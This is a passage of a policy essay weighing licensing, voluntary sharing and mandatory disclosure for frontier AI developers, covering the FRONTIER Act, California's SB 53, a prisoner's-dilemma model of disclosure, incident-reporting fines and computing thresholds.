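The largest difference is that a drug needs a license before it can be sold. Its maker has to show the FDA that it is safe and effective, so missing data counts against the company. The FDA doesn't need to suspect a problem or know which documents to ask for. Without a licensing requirement, officials have to find out that information exists, establish a right to it and enforce that right, usually while the product is already in use. CAISI and UK AISI can't do any of this. The EU's AI Office can, but a developer doesn't need its permission to release a model. China's filing system for public chatbots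 comes closest to a drug license.

The export order of June 2026 briefly gave the American government similar power over Anthropic. Unlike a license, the order did not state in advance what the company had to show.

Licensing works only if the regulator can review applications on time. The 2016 reform made the regulation of industrial chemicals more like that of drugs by requiring the EPA to make a decision on each new chemical before a company could manufacture it. In 2023 GAO found that the agency typically met its 90-day deadline less than 10 percent of the time. A delay of a few months is a minor problem for a chemical that will sell for decades, but an AI model could be its developer's best for only that long. An understaffed AI regulator would face strong pressure to approve models without reading the files.

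A license to sell would also miss models that a company never sells. Drug law covers part of this gap, because an American company generally needs the FDA's clearance before it tests a new drug on people. But unlike the volunteers who bear the risk in a drug trial, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and a rule that applied only from release would have come too late to help it.

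## Should sharing be voluntary or required?

A license to sell gives officials the most leverage, but the debate in Washington is mostly about whether federal law should take the smaller step of requiring developers to share information or leave sharing voluntary.

### The case for asking

The Trump administration prefers asking companies to share over requiring them to. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet on the June 2026 order, the White House promises to work "hand-in-hand with American industry" so that the country stays ahead without burdening its innovators. The week before, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", NDTV reported. An earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the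 White House scrapped it in May, according to The Next Web.

Good practical reasons support this preference. Two parties can change an agreement as soon as both want to, and CAISI rewrote its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic less than two years after signing them. A developer that dislikes a voluntary arrangement can leave, so it has no reason to sue, whereas xAI sued California over its training-data law. Companies also know better than officials what they can measure, and their engineers will probably explain more to a tester they see as a colleague than to an inspector who might fine them.

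Voluntary sharing also suits an agency with few technical staff. An agency running a mandatory system needs people to write rules, chase late filings and defend lawsuits before it can review any reports. With voluntary sharing, CAISI can have those people test models instead.

These advantages depend on companies being free to refuse. Fortune (2026) reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the administration's unpublished August framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. If Thierer is right, companies bear the burdens of regulation without published rules or a clear way to appeal.

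### The case for requiring

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, argues that AI companies need clear federal rules just as carmakers, banks and drug companies do. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, says, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception."

In October 2026, Carson's group proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Companies do this work internally, often with unreleased models, so outsiders have almost no other way to learn about it.

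Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a more alarming argument for compulsion in *The Closing Window*. Barnett's main concern is whether governments could still halt AI development if they decided they had to. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run the finished model, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Governments would therefore need to know about a catastrophically dangerous model before anyone finished training it. Barnett wants developers to report model abilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and suggests going as far as stationing inspectors permanently at the company, as is done at American nuclear plants.

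People who doubt that such models are coming soon will find permanent inspectors excessive. But basic reports cost much less, and these doubters would need evidence from inside the companies to show they were right.

A legal duty can also outlast the people who favor sharing. A new chief executive can end a voluntary program, and a new president can end an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's reporting requirement. Only Congress can repeal a statute, although an administration can decline to enforce it.

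### When the careful company loses ground

Competition gives companies a reason to want disclosure required by law. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to disclose their safety test results. The invented numbers below show how well each developer does overall, including the effects of customers, investors and lawsuits.

| | B discloses | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
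| A withholds | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B discloses, A gets 3 by disclosing and 4 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 1 by disclosing and 2 by withholding. A always gets 1 more by withholding, and the same is true for B. Both therefore withhold and get 2, although they would each get 3 if both disclosed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A law can make disclosing the better choice if the expected penalty for withholding is above 1. If the regulator catches only a quarter of violations, the fine must exceed 4. With a fine of 6, the expected penalty is 1.5, so by withholding, A gets only 2.5 when B discloses and 0.5 when B withholds. Both developers now disclose and get 3 each without paying the fine, so a purely selfish company could sensibly lobby for this law.

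California's maximum fine of $1 million looks small by the same arithmetic. If the state caught a quarter of violations, the fine would deter a company only if it stood to gain less than $250,000 by withholding.

The example assumes that the developers choose only once. If they instead choose every year, and each stops disclosing for good once the other withholds, a developer that withholds gains 1 this year but loses 1 in every later year. If it cares half as much about each year as about the year before, those losses are worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which adds up to 1 and cancels the gain. Developers that care at least this much about later years can keep disclosing without any law.

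That argument supports voluntary agreements, but both of its assumptions are harder to meet in AI. Developers must care enough about later years, and a company that expects the next year or two to decide the market won't. Each developer must also be able to see whether the other disclosed, which is hard when companies report to governments in confidence.

The example also leaves out the public, who may gain much more from disclosure than either company loses, or may be worse off if disclosure helps attackers. It assumes that both developers already have test results, but a real company could avoid the fine by not running the test.

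Developers seem to recognize the problem. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for pacing the development of powerful models and committed to independent evaluators. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed this and urged the government to make the commitments enforceable.

### Trust but verify

A mixed system would let companies design their own safety practices, require them to disclose those practices, and have someone else check their claims. Bommasani and colleagues called this approach "trust but verify" in their 2025 report for California. It is meant to address what the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may lock in bad rules but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for writing better rules later.

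California's SB 53 is the main example of required sharing, but so far it relies on trust more than verification, because officials can't test the models or routinely read what developers redact. Singer and colleagues support the law as a first step. They say California still needs better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that can do AI research by itself.

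The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would take this approach further. The version they introduced in July 2026 covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties increase with size, as Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

- Every covered developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
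- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, undergo yearly audits and report catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also hire a government-licensed verification organization, which could read its unredacted records at any time.

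The verification organization would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough, which the Illinois audits don't do. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The summary's definition of an incident also includes stolen weights and loss of control even if no one is hurt, which would close a large gap in the state laws.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. Even if officials caught only one in four such violations, the expected fine could be about $91 million, enough to offset a gain of that size.

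The commerce secretary could suspend a dangerous model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. The secretary would have to state the basis for the order and, if the developer asked, justify it at a hearing. Anthropic had neither protection in June. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through such an order, though they might still try to use export controls by giving a different reason.

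In return, the bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risk. A competing proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would let states go further. Its three sponsors released an outline on November 19 that includes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

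Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version on the same day as the SAFE AI outline, with the full text to follow, so details of the July bill may change. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce theirs again.

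Some companies also want a federal law. OpenAI's June blueprint would write the three state laws into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized in October over its safety standards, provisions for outside assurance and effect on state laws. So two leading developers accept some legal requirements, and much of the remaining dispute is over how strict they should be and whether states may add to them.

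### Setting standards instead

Musser thinks lawmakers are too quick to require disclosure, often because they can't agree on what companies should achieve. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that a program for predicting which defendants would reoffend was more likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants than for white ones. Lawmakers might have set a fairness standard, but researchers showed that no program can satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once when groups reoffend at different rates. Attention moved to making companies reveal biased training data, though disclosure alone doesn't make predictions fairer. Musser suggests that a company might prefer a clear numerical limit that let it keep its data secret.

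A standard for frontier models might require that a team of specialists be unable to get useful help from the model with a biological weapon after 500 hours of trying. The developer could choose how to meet the standard and would not have to reveal its training data. It would also have less reason to claim that the government had taken its trade secrets. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would develop tests of AI risk and apply them before a model's broad release, according to SiliconANGLE.

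But somebody still has to test the model, and a good tester will often want a version without safeguards. Volkswagen cheated to meet a numerical standard in the laboratory. Officials would also need incident reports to learn that 500 hours was too few. Standards could replace much of the disclosure about training data, but they make access to the model more important.

### What the disagreement turns on

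How much it matters if one developer refuses to share depends on what the government wants to know. Information from most of the leading developers may be enough to follow general trends in AI. It may not be enough to find a dangerous model, because the developer that refused may be the one that has it.

The leading American developers fairly rarely refuse outright to share information, and five have signed testing agreements with CAISI. Companies more often hold back particular facts. OpenAI held back most of its incidents, and several developers held back the training-data summaries that European law required. Requiring disclosure therefore seems most useful for getting specific facts from companies that already cooperate. It would do little about a foreign developer that publishes its weights and ignores American law.

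Nobody seems to have measured whether compulsion makes AI companies less candid. Government testers got their best-documented results working with engineers who chose to help them. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas partly with blog posts, as one would expect from a company defending itself. But in aviation, where accident reports are compulsory, people still volunteer plenty of reports of near misses. A duty to report basic facts probably harms candor less than punishing people for what they report.

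Agencies may also lack the money and staff to use what they receive. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, less than developers spend on training one leading model. Agencies also compete for staff with the companies they oversee. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, one has gone to Anthropic, and one of the advisers has gone to OpenAI.

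A shortage of experts weakens both voluntary and required sharing, because someone has to test the models companies volunteer and read the reports they are compelled to file. The FRONTIER Act would give much of this work to verification organizations hired by the developers. That would save public money but give the organizations a reason to please the developers. The bill would also require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the organizations were still independent.

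Opponents of regulation also fear that rules will protect large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more revenue. The FRONTIER Act's size limits reduce much of this problem. The smallest developer that needed an audit would be spending about $333 million a year on AI. If the audit cost $3 million a year, a hypothetical figure, it would add less than 1 percent to that spending. A startup that spent too little to need an audit would still have to publish model reports and report incidents, but only if it had trained a very large model.

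Voluntary systems can also favor large companies. The White House showed its framework to the companies it invited, and Fortune reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. Startups that haven't seen the rules can't prepare for them. In September, more than two dozen organizations asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

### Designs in between

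One compromise is to require incident reports but protect companies that file them promptly. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set up a confidential way to report incidents and let filers correct their reports later, according to PolicyRisk (2026). But confidentiality doesn't stop the government from using a report against the company that filed it. A 2015 American law on sharing information about cyberattacks went further by limiting how regulators could use what companies shared.

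A reduced fine can encourage companies to report incidents, but the discount has to be large. If the fine is $1 million and officials would discover only a quarter of unreported incidents, a company that stays silent pays $250,000 on average. Halving the fine for companies that report would still leave them paying $500,000, twice as much. The fine for a prompt report would have to be below $250,000, or officials would have to catch more of the companies that stay silent. Protecting whistleblowers helps officials catch them, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the Senate to pass a bill that would protect AI employees who blow the whistle.

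The reduced penalty should apply only to the failure that the company reports, and only if the company wasn't reckless. Otherwise a developer could run a dangerous test, report the damage within the hour and avoid most of the penalty. Victims should keep their right to sue.

As another compromise, Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed that developers be required to pass federal reviews to remain eligible for government contracts, according to Index.vn. The reviews would cover whether models can help with cyberattacks and weapons. Officials could probably start this faster than Congress could pass a law, and a company that agrees to share secrets in exchange for a contract has a weak claim that the government took them. But the requirement wouldn't apply to developers that sell nothing to the government. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, companies would also want the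 conditions in writing, with a promise that officials won't add unrelated demands later.

Duties could instead begin when a model reaches a certain level of ability. This seems fairer than counting arithmetic operations, since a model's abilities make it dangerous, and the June order already uses such a threshold for hacking. But someone has to test the model to find out whether it qualifies, whereas the amount of computing is known before training starts. A developer can therefore delay its duties by testing late or badly.

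Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends choosing developers for review instead of individual models. A modest model can become much more capable when its developer gives it better tools or more computing power, so a review of the model alone may miss the danger. A sensible policy would combine the two approaches by requiring every developer above a spending or computing threshold to test its models, and imposing stricter duties when the results are worrying.

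Any computing threshold will need regular changes, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below the threshold in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. Yet the summary of the July bill mentions only a power to raise that threshold, not to lower it.
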